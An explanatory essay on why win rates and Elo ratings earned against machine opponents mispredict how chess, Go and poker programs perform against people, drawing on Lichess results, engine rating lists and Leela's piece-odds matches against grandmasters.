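# Why strength measured against machine opponents mispredicts performance against people

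## What a strength figure measures

Developers who build a system to play a game, negotiate or withstand attack usually test it against other machines. The opponents may be rival programs, earlier copies of the same program, language models acting as customers, or software that searches for weaknesses. Machine opponents are cheap and can play thousands of games overnight. The result is a strength figure, such as a win rate, a rating or an average profit per hand. That figure depends on the opponents as well as the system, and it can be badly wrong about how the system will perform against people.

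Strength measured against machines can overstate or understate performance against people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that a human expert learned a trick from another program's games and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked bot running KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess model whose rating on the same website was about 600 points higher against people (2895) than against programs (2299).

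Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that no contest between a person and a machine is completely fair, because the two differ so much in how they perceive, act and prepare. They may well be right, but fairness is a separate issue from the narrower question of whether a score against one set of opponents predicts the score against another.

The evidence comes from four kinds of system. Chess engines such as Stockfish search possible continuations and use a neural network to evaluate the positions they reach. Go programs such as KataGo also search, guided by a network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Poker programs cannot see the opponent's cards, so they must mix bluffs and honest bets in the right proportions. Their results are given in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, written mbb/hand. Agents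 built on large language models hold conversations and take actions such as issuing a refund or agreeing on a price. Their developers often test them with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer or counterpart.

### Opponent pools and average scores

An opponent pool is a set of opponents together with the frequency of each. Write P(o) for the share of games that a system plays against opponent o, and u(system, o) for its average result in those games, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The system's average score in the pool is then

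u(system, P) = Σ P(o) × u(system, o),

with the sum running over every opponent in the pool. A win rate on a test report is an estimate of this quantity for whatever pool the testers put together. Users of the system will meet some other pool, Q. The difference between P and Q is an opponent-pool shift, and it can move the score even if the system plays exactly as it did before.

Suppose a system wins 90% of its games against ordinary opponents and 10% against exploiters, who know a weakness in the system and target it. If 1% of opponents are exploiters, the system's average score is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. If 30% are exploiters, it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

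How far can a shift move the score? There is an exact limit:

|u(system, P) − u(system, Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q) × (highest u − lowest u).

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between P(o) and Q(o). It is the share of the first pool that must be replaced to get the second. Going from P to Q moves that share of probability from some opponents to others, and each unit moved can change the score by no more than the gap between the system's best and worst results. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) contains a formal proof, and *Partially ordered models* (2010) adds that the limit is always reached when there are only two kinds of opponent. In the example, 29% of the pool changes and the results span 0.8, so the limit is 0.29 × 0.8 = 0.232, exactly the drop from 0.892 to 0.66.

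The inequality is uninformative for a shift from machines to people if every opponent is counted separately. No individual belongs to both pools, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the inequality limits the change in score only to the whole range of results. To get a useful limit, testers have to group opponents by how they play, so that the system scores about the same against everyone in a group, but a tester who has never seen an exploiter has no reason to create a group for exploiters.

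The tester is also unlikely to notice the exploiters from the test score. In the 99-to-1 pool, they lower the average win rate from 0.900 to 0.892, a drop smaller than the sampling error over 1,000 games, which is about 0.01. Over 100 games, the chance of meeting no exploiters at all is more than one in three.

The limit restricts the size of the change, which can go in either direction. For example, a program might often make small tactical errors that other programs nearly always exploit but most people miss. It could score 0.4 against machines and 0.8 against people, so a developer who looked only at the machine figure would underestimate its score against people by half.

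### Elo ratings

Win rates are awkward to compare when systems have faced different opponents, so chess players and, later, AI researchers adopted the system of Arpad Elo, a chess master and physicist. An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score is

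E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

The Elo formula converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, which is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 600 gives about 0.97. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) describes a lead of 400 points as odds of ten to one, and *Elo Uncovered* (2023) applies the same formula to comparisons between language models. The formula does not separate wins from draws, as *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) notes, so a player who usually draws can have the same rating as one who often wins and often loses.

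After each game, the player's rating changes by a constant times the actual result minus the expected one. The rating settles, apart from random fluctuation, when the two balance over the games the player actually gets. If a system enters a pool whose members already have settled ratings, its own rating settles where its expected score, averaged over the pool, equals its actual average score u(system, P). The rating is therefore that average score on a different scale, adjusted for the opponents' ratings. If all the opponents in the worked example have the same rating, a score of 0.892 places the system about 367 points above them and a score of 0.66 about 115 points above, a drop of about 250 points with no change in how the system plays.

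The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating in a pool changes no prediction, and the zero point is a convention. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives perfect play a rating of zero, which is possible only in games small enough for a program to play perfectly. In other games, a rating of 2500 among people and a rating of 2500 among programs are on separate scales unless enough players compete in both pools to link them.

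Correcting for opponents' ratings would be enough to carry a figure from one pool to the next if a single number captured everything about a player that affects the result. The formula makes this strong assumption. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) describe the usual statistical interpretation, in which each player also has a fixed true strength that the ratings gradually approach. The formula also implies that odds multiply along a chain of players. If A is a ten-to-one favourite over B, and B is a ten-to-one favourite over C, then A must be a hundred-to-one favourite over C.

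*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which the best player can get a lower rating than a weaker one, even though the order of merit is clear. For example, suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If all three meet equally often, A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.70. B gets the higher rating because B beats C far more often than A does, although A is the favourite in every game A plays. If C leaves the pool, A gets the higher rating.

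Non-transitivity causes a worse problem. It occurs when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that unless the players' results fit the multiplying-odds pattern exactly, there are at least two ways of pairing the same players that lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which some pairs never meet. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If A and C each play only B, the ratings settle with A about 191 points above B and B about 191 above C. The formula then gives A an expected score of 0.90 against C, but the true figure is 0.25. If all three pairs meet equally often, the ratings come out equal and don't help predict any of the games.

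### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors also shows how a player could be safe against every pool. It is a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value, the average result each side can secure with good enough play. With the scoring used above, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.5.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each move at random with probability one third. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. If a win scores 1 and a tie 0.5, the best response to someone who always plays rock is paper, which scores 1. A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best response scores against it than against an equilibrium strategy. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues,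 2017) uses the same definition for poker. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each is much less exploitable. Paper is again the best response, but it scores only 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the exploitability is 0.05.

The one-third mixture is safe, but it can't exploit weak opponents. It averages 0.5 against everybody, even an opponent who always plays rock. In a pool where 80% of opponents always play rock, 10% always play paper and 10% always play scissors, a player who always chooses paper averages 0.85, while the equilibrium player averages 0.5. If the shares of rock and scissors are swapped, the paper player drops to 0.15 and the equilibrium player stays at 0.5. In terms of the earlier inequality, the equilibrium player's results have no spread, so no shift in the pool can lower that average.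 In richer games, an equilibrium strategy scores more when opponents blunder, so its average varies from pool to pool, but it never falls below the guaranteed value.

Many strong programs get their skill from self-play, training in which a system learns from games against itself or its own earlier versions. Developers hope that each new version will exploit the last one's weaknesses, so that training removes them. The simplest form of self-play, in which each version learns only to beat the one before it, fails in rock-paper-scissors. A version that plays rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats its predecessor, but none is better overall. If each version instead responds to the average of all earlier versions, that average approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium,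 as Wang and colleagues note, but a real training run is finite, and Go has about 10^172 possible positions. The run covers the positions that the system's own habits lead to, and those habits also determine which opponents it learns from.

For games of that size, nobody can compute the best response to a program, so nobody can compute its exploitability. Researchers can instead search for an opponent that beats it. One way is to train an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one fixed victim by legal play, which may be weak against everyone else. Any opponent that beats the program sets a lower limit on its exploitability, but a failed search sets no upper limit, because it may have missed an opponent that would win.

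### Average-case and worst-case strength

Average-case strength is u(system, P), the system's average score against a stated pool P. Worst-case strength is the system's lowest average score against any legal opponent, which in a two-player zero-sum game equals the value of the game minus the system's exploitability. The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Against the rock-heavy pool, always playing paper scores 0.85 and uniform random play scores 0.5, but against an opponent who always plays scissors, paper scores 0 and random play still scores 0.5.

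Most tests against machines estimate average-case strength in a pool of opponents that the tester chose. Testers who train a dedicated attacker are trying to measure the worst case. Human opponents as a group fall somewhere between the two. Most of them are not looking for a flaw in the system, could not calculate a best response, and make errors that a program would not make, so a system may do better against them than its machine scores suggest. But a person who loses can try something else next time, which a fixed test program does not do, and a few people will have the motive and patience to find what works.

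In the worked example, the system's average score depends on a single unknown, a, the share of games in which the opponent is an exploiter. The average is 0.9 − 0.8a, so it is 0.9 with no exploiters, 0.5 when half the games are against them, and 0.1 when all are. A test against machines can measure the 0.9 fairly precisely, and a good automated attacker may find the 0.1, but neither test measures a among the people who will use the system. That share may also change, because it depends on what they stand to gain by winning and on how hard the weakness is to find and use.

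## Chess ratings that hold only among the players who produced them

Hobbyists have published ratings of chess programs since at least 1985, and the numbers look just like those that FIDE, the international chess federation, gives human tournament players. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about a chess program that taught itself, reports that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, had a FIDE rating of 2853 in September 2015. The strongest engines now have ratings of 3600 or more on their own lists. But the two groups have played very few games against each other, so the difference between their ratings means little.

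### How two pools drift apart

In the plain Elo system, the winner of a game gains as many points as the loser gives up. A group whose members play only each other therefore keeps the average rating it started with, however strong its members are. Suppose a website starts people at 1500 and programs at 2000, and the two groups never play each other. The average program's rating will stay 500 points above the average person's, whether the program would score 60% against that person or win every game. Only games between the groups can correct the difference, because they move points from the overrated group to the underrated one.

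Lichess, a free chess website, comes close to this case. Its rating system, Glicko-2, is based on Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is, so gains and losses don't balance exactly. Even so, people start at 1500, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) gives their average as 1525. Programs play under accounts marked as bots, which start at 2000 according to Burgos Sánchez's *Is Lichess Elo system OK?* (2023). People rarely play them. Those who do usually choose unrated games, Amanj Sherwany reports in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, a 2021 forum discussion with the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman. A list posted in the same discussion covers 69 bots with at least 500 games of blitz, in which each side has only a few minutes. Their median rating was 2134, not far from where bots start.

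Less than two weeks later, in the same discussion, Kaufman (2022) found a bot that had played enough people to allow a comparison between the pools. Safrad 2.2.40, a weak engine, had a Lichess blitz rating of 1705 from games against both people and engines. It kept gaining points against people and losing them to other engines. Over its last fifty suitable games against people, it performed at about 1800. Fifty games leave a sampling error of roughly 50 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, the bot's rating depends on how many of its challengers are people.

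### Why engine lists have their own scale

CCRL, the best-known engine list, comes from volunteers who play engines against each other at fixed speeds and fit ratings to all the results at once. The results determine only the differences between ratings, so the testers must fix a value for some engine or group of engines, known as the anchor. CCRL keeps separate lists for different speeds, and Stockfish 17.1 is rated almost 3800 on the blitz list but 3600 on a slower one. De Billoëz argued in *Real engine ELO* (2026) that at least one of these ratings must be wrong. John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, replied that the lists are "two unconnected pools of players", each accurate about the engines in it.

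The SSDF, a Swedish chess-computer association, once tried to keep its ratings in line with human ratings by repeatedly lowering its entire list. The corrections Kominek cites from 1985 to 2000 add up to about 280 points. The last one took off 100 points because the top programs were rated too high compared with people. Kominek adds that the data connecting the two groups were never as good as the testers wanted. *Giraffe* notes that by 2015 there were still too few games between programs and people with official ratings to establish an accurate conversion.

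An anchor fixes the level of a rating list, but the distances between engines also depend on how the testers run the games. Draws, for example, limit how far apart two ratings can get. Suppose the weaker of two engines can force a draw in 20% of games and loses the rest. The stronger one then scores 0.9, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. That lead cannot grow, however much the stronger engine improves, as long as the weaker one can still force those draws.

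Kominek saw what looks like this effect in Stockfish. He gave several versions more and more search per move, and above a certain amount each version played only against itself with different amounts of search. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3600. The newer versions are far stronger, but they could always draw from some of the starting positions, so extra search earned them fewer points. Version 10 was also rated above version 11, but when Kominek later played the two against each other at the highest search setting, version 11 scored 55.6% over 648 games. The ratings had put them in the wrong order because no games at those settings connected them.

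The measured rating gap between engines also depends on the opening. Kominek compared ten top engines with twelve others rated about 160 points lower, using 324 starting positions. The average gap between the groups was 84 points from one position, where about 80% of games were drawn, and 244 points from another, where about half were drawn. The standard starting position was the third worst of the 324 at separating the groups.

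Set openings would also take away part of strong players' advantage, because these players know their chosen openings better than their opponents do and would have to start from positions they had never prepared (Blass, 2019, *Schizophrenic rating model for Leela*). Nobody has human results under CCRL's conditions. The software that fits the ratings also makes a difference. Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, reports that CCRL and a rival list, CEGT, roughly agree near 3500, but that CCRL's ratings are 200 to 250 points higher for engines at the level of strong amateurs.

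An engine built differently from the rest may have no single rating that predicts its results. Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing itself, evaluates positions very well but is weaker at short tactical calculations. In the discussion with Blass, Kai Laskos describes playing it in 1,000 very fast games against each of seven conventional engines. Its results fitted a mixture of two players rated 1,070 points apart, with nearly equal weights. Under that fit, Leela would be rated about 2775 if it played engines rated 2700, and about 3285 if it played engines rated 3400. Laskos suspects that people would show the same pattern against conventional engines, but nobody has the thousands of games needed to check.

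### Estimates of engine strength against people

In *Humanized Engine Rating List* (June 2021), Kaufman tried to estimate how engines would perform against people with FIDE ratings between 2200 and 2900. Such games are scarce, so Kaufman used Leela as a substitute for a strong human. On an ordinary processor, Leela could examine only about ten positions a second, so it played good moves with an occasional tactical blunder, much as a top player does in a fast game. Most conventional engines on the list played 200 games against it. Kaufman then set Leela's rating at 3100 because this gave figures broadly consistent with engines' known results against people.

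The rating differences between engines were much smaller than in direct games between them. Stockfish 13 got 3594 at blitz and 3412 at rapid (fifteen minutes a side plus ten seconds a move). Blass objected that Leela is a poor model of a person because it plays the opening better than people do and the endgame worse. Kaufman accepted this but argued that the spread of the ratings should still be about right, even if particular engines were rated too high or too low. That seems fair, though the overall level of the ratings depends on Kaufman's judgement about where to anchor them.

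A contributor to *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* offers a simpler rule of thumb:

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840.

Under this rule, a 100-point difference on the engine list corresponds to only 70 points against people, and the two scales agree at 2800. Engines rated below 2800 would therefore do better against people than their CCRL ratings suggest, and engines rated above it would do worse. Safrad, which had a CCRL blitz rating of 1008, did do better, and Kaufman converted its results against people into a FIDE rating of about 1683. The rule gives 1546, which covers only about 80% of the difference. It may also be too low at 2800, since Kaufman, in *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), calls the CCRL list "conservative by FIDE standards".

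### One network, rated 2299 and 2895

All these conversions compare engines that played mostly in one pool, but a chess model built by Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind played in both. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, with 270 million parameters. Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, and the model learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, it rates each legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without searching through the continuations.

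The team tested the network twice at blitz on Lichess. In one trial, it accepted challenges from anyone, but people made up less than 4.5% of its games, and it reached a rating of 2299 after 228 games. In the other, it refused challenges from bots and reached 2895 after 174 games against people. If both ratings were on a single scale, the 596-point gap would mean that the network should score about 97% against an identical copy of itself.

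| Player | Internal tournament | Lichess, mostly bots | Lichess, people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 2940 | not tested |
| Leela, with search | 2858 | 2620 | not tested |

The network's two ratings of 2299 match because the team anchored the tournament ratings at that value. The training data came from Stockfish set to 50 milliseconds per legal move. If the network's 2895 and Stockfish's 2713 were on the same scale, the network would score about 74% against that Stockfish setting. Their tournament ratings imply about 9%.

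Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. One is that people resign when they are losing badly, while bots play on and sometimes benefit because the network is poor at finishing games. The network sorts winning chances into 128 bands, so several moves can fall into the top band when it is far ahead. It also has no memory of its previous moves and may switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. The team had already reduced the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had winning chances above 99%.

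Resignations are unlikely to explain much of the gap. A player whose true strength was 2895 should score 97% against bots rated 2299, but the network's rating implies a score of about 50%. To lose that much by drawing games it should have won, the network would have to do so in about 94% of its games. Even if it lost those games instead, it would have to do so in nearly half of its games.

Another possible reason is that the two pools are miscalibrated. Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position was rated 2940 on Lichess after 42 games, 45 points above the network's rating against people. Kaufman estimated that the older Stockfish 13 would perform at 3594 against people at blitz. The difference of about 650 points is very rough, because the two figures come from different scales, hardware and versions. Still, it suggests that strong bots on Lichess are rated several hundred points too low by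 human standards, and miscalibration of that size could produce the whole gap by itself.

The remaining suggestion is that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely than people do. The team asked players of national master level and above to study the network's games. They described an aggressive style, with frequent sacrifices that set opponents difficult problems but were not always sound. In one game, the network gave up a piece in a sacrifice that Stockfish's analysis shows was unjustified, but its human opponent missed the narrow path to an advantage and blundered six moves later. Most of the network's losses to bots each came from a single tactical blunder. This is good evidence that the effect is real, but the masters did not measure how many rating points it accounts for.

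The experiment can't separate miscalibration from tactical mistakes, because only one player went through both trials. That player's 596-point gap combines a shift that affects all bots with any effects specific to this network. If the team had also run a conventional engine against people only, its gap would have provided an estimate of the general shift.

Lichess's matchmaking does not pair people with bots, so a person has to find a bot and challenge it. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* argues that people who do this are probably unlike ordinary players. A member of the team replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against people, and the critic withdrew the main objection. The team member also said that many opponents rated around 1500 were much stronger players using fake accounts. That would make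 the network's rating of 2895 too low, since beating them earned it too few points. Scores this lopsided also make a rating imprecise, since a score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 points and 99% to about 800.

### Calibration work in 2025 and 2026

Later research has not settled how much of the gap comes from each cause. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another network of the same size to predict Stockfish's preferred move. It played both people and bots on Lichess, and the researchers note that they could not control who challenged it. Its rating was 1550 at ordinary chess and 1571 at Chess960, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it fell from third place out of six at ordinary chess to fifth at Chess960. The researchers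 suggest that people also play worse when they can't use memorised openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any position. If so, the network was weaker at Chess960, but this showed only against Stockfish because its human opponents were weaker too. Lichess rates each variant separately, though, so its two ratings are not strictly comparable.

Ratings can change even when the program and the website stay the same. Ruoss and colleagues tested Leela's move-choosing network, playing without search, and it reached a blitz rating of 2224 on Lichess after 37 games. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested the same release of the network and got 2099, although its rating in their internal tournament was only 24 points lower than in the earlier study's. They used more randomness in the opening moves, which may account for some of the difference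 on Lichess.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated playing strength. Those five used different rating systems and opponents, so their ratings cannot be fairly compared with each other or with Lichess ratings. One of them used Maia, a family of bots trained to imitate people at particular rating levels, to estimate where weakened versions of Stockfish fall on the Lichess scale, then tested its own model against those versions. The model's rating therefore depends on how closely Maia resembles the people it imitates, including in its mistakes.

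Chessiverse, a company that offers chess bots for people to play, now keeps the two kinds of evidence separate. Pettersson's *How Chessiverse Bot Ratings Work* (2025) describes calibrating more than 600 bots to Lichess blitz ratings using a set of anchor bots and millions of games. Chessiverse's *Bots 3.0* explains that each bot also has a second rating, which changes with its results against users. If the company published both ratings for every bot, readers could see how the gap between them varies with strength and playing style.

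### Anti-computer chess and its end

In the 1990s and early 2000s, some of the difference between machine and human results came from people who deliberately exploited programs' weaknesses by aiming for closed positions with locked pawns, where long-term plans mattered more than calculation. A contributor to the discussion with Blass recalls that programs of the late 1990s were much stronger than people at tactics and much weaker at positional play. People and programs shared one rating pool on the Internet Chess Club at the time, and some human blitz ratings rose well above 3000.

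Garry Kasparov used this approach to win a game against the program X3D Fritz in 2003, in a match that ended 2–2. Nobody established how many rating points it was worth. *A direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* notes that the benefit depended on the player's skill at it and on how deeply the program searched. Faster hardware and better programs soon made it much less effective. The chess computer Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

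At ordinary chess, with a full set of pieces on each side, today's engines beat every human, so a machine rating mispredicts the margin but not the winner. The rule of thumb converts Stockfish's 3600 on the slower CCRL list to about 3360 against people. A player with Carlsen's 2853 would then have an expected score of about 5%, mostly from draws. If the estimate were 200 points too high, the expected score would be about 15%.

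## Why the best play against a machine is not the best play against a person

Engines beat every human player at ordinary chess, so it hardly matters what kind of opponent their calculations assume. Strong players can get a close game only if the engine starts without one of its pieces, which is called giving odds. Settings that work well against other engines can work badly in odds games.

An engine trained by self-play learns to evaluate a position by how games between copies of itself turn out from there. Its search then looks for the opponent's strongest reply to each move. Both steps assume an opponent as good as the engine. That assumption is sensible against another engine, but against a person it leads the engine to reject any move that has a refutation, however hard the refutation is to find.

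Suppose an engine in a losing position can choose between a solid move and a trap. The table gives its expected score in each case.

| Engine's move | Opponent finds the best reply | Opponent misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Solid move | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Trap | 0.00 | 0.80 |

An engine that scores each move by the opponent's best reply gives the solid move 0.10 and the trap 0, so it plays the solid move. If the opponent misses the best reply with probability q, the solid move scores 0.10 + 0.10q and the trap scores 0.80q, so the trap is better whenever q is above one in seven. Against a person who misses the best reply 30% of the time, the trap scores 0.24 and the solid move 0.13. Against an engine that misses it 2% of the time, the trap scores 0.016 and the solid move 0.102. A developer who tested only against engines would reject the version that plays the trap, even though it does better against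 people.

Kaufman gave an example from a real game in a discussion with Brunetti (2024), *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Black was losing whatever happened. One move gave up a rook that White was certain to take. The other kept the rook but allowed a checkmate that began with a sacrifice. Brunetti preferred to give up the rook to avoid immediate mate. Kaufman preferred to keep it because even a grandmaster might miss the sacrifice, and a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance.

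### How Leela learned to play a piece down

The Leela developers first handled odds games with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for each position, and the program shifts these chances to match a playing level and rating gap entered by the user. The suggested settings for knight odds were a level of 2700 and a gap of 250 points. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares using contempt to asking for opening ideas against someone rated 400 points lower. The larger the gap, the more Leela favors complicated positions.

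Contempt changes how Leela evaluates positions but not which moves its network suggests, so it needs a search of at least 10,000 positions to have its full effect. Contempt also worked poorly with large handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces were removed. Without its bishops, Leela neglected weaknesses among its pawns as if the bishops were still there to cover them.

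The developers then trained networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. The human side has included Maia and similar networks. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated games for several of the later networks, explains in Kaufman's discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns strong play for the side with the missing piece and human play for the other, so its search can look for moves that people are likely to answer badly. Each network starts from an existing strong one and trains on 100,000 to 500,000 games.

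Too much search can still make the result worse. Leela's search spends more time on replies that turn out well for the opponent, so the longer Leela searches, the stronger the opponent it plans against. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how often Leela won at queen odds against a fixed opponent when Leela used ordinary search and when it used a modified version.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
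|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela played worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. Search-contempt avoids this by searching Leela's own moves fully but limiting the search of the opponent's replies, in effect assuming an opponent who thinks only briefly. Once the search has visited a position with the opponent to move a set number of times, it records how often it chose each reply. It then keeps picking replies in those proportions, even if deeper search shows that some of them are blunders.

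This makes Leela willing to play moves that a better opponent would punish. In one of Joshi's examples, from a game with full sets of pieces, search-contempt pushed a pawn in a level position because a quick evaluation rated the resulting position about even. The true evaluation was −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. Mcgowan says newer versions split the search between ordinary calculation, which prevents most such blunders, and sampling from the fixed replies.

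The resulting style looks strange by the standards of ordinary engines. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange and aiming for pawn structures that few people have ever played.

### Results by handicap and time limit

Leela plays its odds games fast, so a longer time limit helps only the human. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player, who has the extra material, much more than the stronger one. The table combines Marcogio9's results with matches from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman's discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (December 2025). A limit of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus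 two seconds per move.

| Leela starts without | Time limit | Opponents | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3+2 | Fabiano Caruana | 94% of 9 games |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 88% of 16 games |
| Knight | 15+10 | Aleksandr Lenderman | 83% of 18 games |
| Knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin | 44% of 8 games |
| Rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 68% of 14 games |
| Rook | Mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 75% of 59 games |
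| Rook | 90+30 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 71% of 31 games |
| Queen | 1+0 | Players with Lichess bullet ratings over 3000 | 81% of 446 games |

Benjamin and Caruana played the same bot, Leela, in the same week of January 2025. Caruana, the world number two, managed one draw in nine games, while Benjamin, a much lower-rated grandmaster, won his match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Leela moved almost instantly throughout. Benjamin had an hour plus 30 seconds a move.

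In the Jerusalem rook-odds tournament, the players met at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and could win prize money for wins and draws. Leela had 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses, a score that corresponds to a FIDE rating of about 2321 against those opponents. Its rook-odds blitz results against top-50 grandmasters correspond to 2909. Leela Chess Zero concludes that people who receive rook odds play about 600 points better in classical games than in blitz, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for ordinary chess.

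The true effect of time is probably smaller than 600 points. Leela did better in Jerusalem against stronger, titled opponents, and using its performance rating of 2417 against them would reduce the gap to about 490. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23 and probably stronger than their ratings, which would make 2321 too low. Each of the two main performance ratings also has a sampling error of about 50 points.

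Leela's results are better against titled players partly because it plays as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. When the opening goes badly, it therefore often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw, but stronger ones play on and often lose. At rook odds in Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, which is based on Stockfish's analysis, and some players lost with more than 90%.

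A little extra time can also matter. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started the games without its queen, and its opponent without one knight.

Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organisers allowed three minutes plus one second per move (3+1) instead of three minutes alone (3+0). Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move added over a minute. Leela's performance at 3+1 was over 100 points lower than at the faster limits, although most players had practised at those limits first. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize with 20 points to 14.

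### Who chooses to play

Most of the online results come from people who chose when, how fast and how seriously to play. Kaufman says in the discussion with Brunetti that few of the grandmasters who could score 50% in slower games have been willing to spend the time, "instead preferring to lose at blitz". Casual play and short time limits both make the bots look stronger than they would in a serious match.

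A few enthusiasts can also dominate the totals. Blass counted 177 recent knight-odds games by one international master, who lost 169 and won two. A contributor to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* had played about 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot, many of them at time limits the contributor later gave up as too fast, and won roughly 20%. Averages over games therefore give these players far more weight than someone who tried the bot once.

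Some biases work against the bots. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the queen-for-knight challenge and improved with practice. The rules also let players count any 30 games in a row, so they could benefit from a lucky streak. Some people play in ways that Leela's training did not prepare it for. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, whose Lichess rating is about 2080, drew nine of ten games at queen-for-knight odds and lost the other. In three rook-odds games that Restrepo posted, the method was to lock the pawns and move a knight or the king back and forth until the position repeated.

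### Odds bots against human-like bots

The developers choose between new versions mainly by playing them against networks trained on human games. Kaufman reports that the odds bots are "way better than any normal engine" at giving odds to these opponents. He thinks their advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear. That makes sense because some of what the odds bots learn is useful against anyone, such as avoiding even exchanges when behind, since it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. Kaufman gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on specifically human mistakes.

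Two results against people can be roughly compared. Leela scored 83% against Lenderman at 15+10. The best earlier result at that time limit, according to Marcogio9, was by the engine Komodo Dragon, which had 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. The difference is about 400 Elo points if the opponents were equally strong, which nobody has checked.

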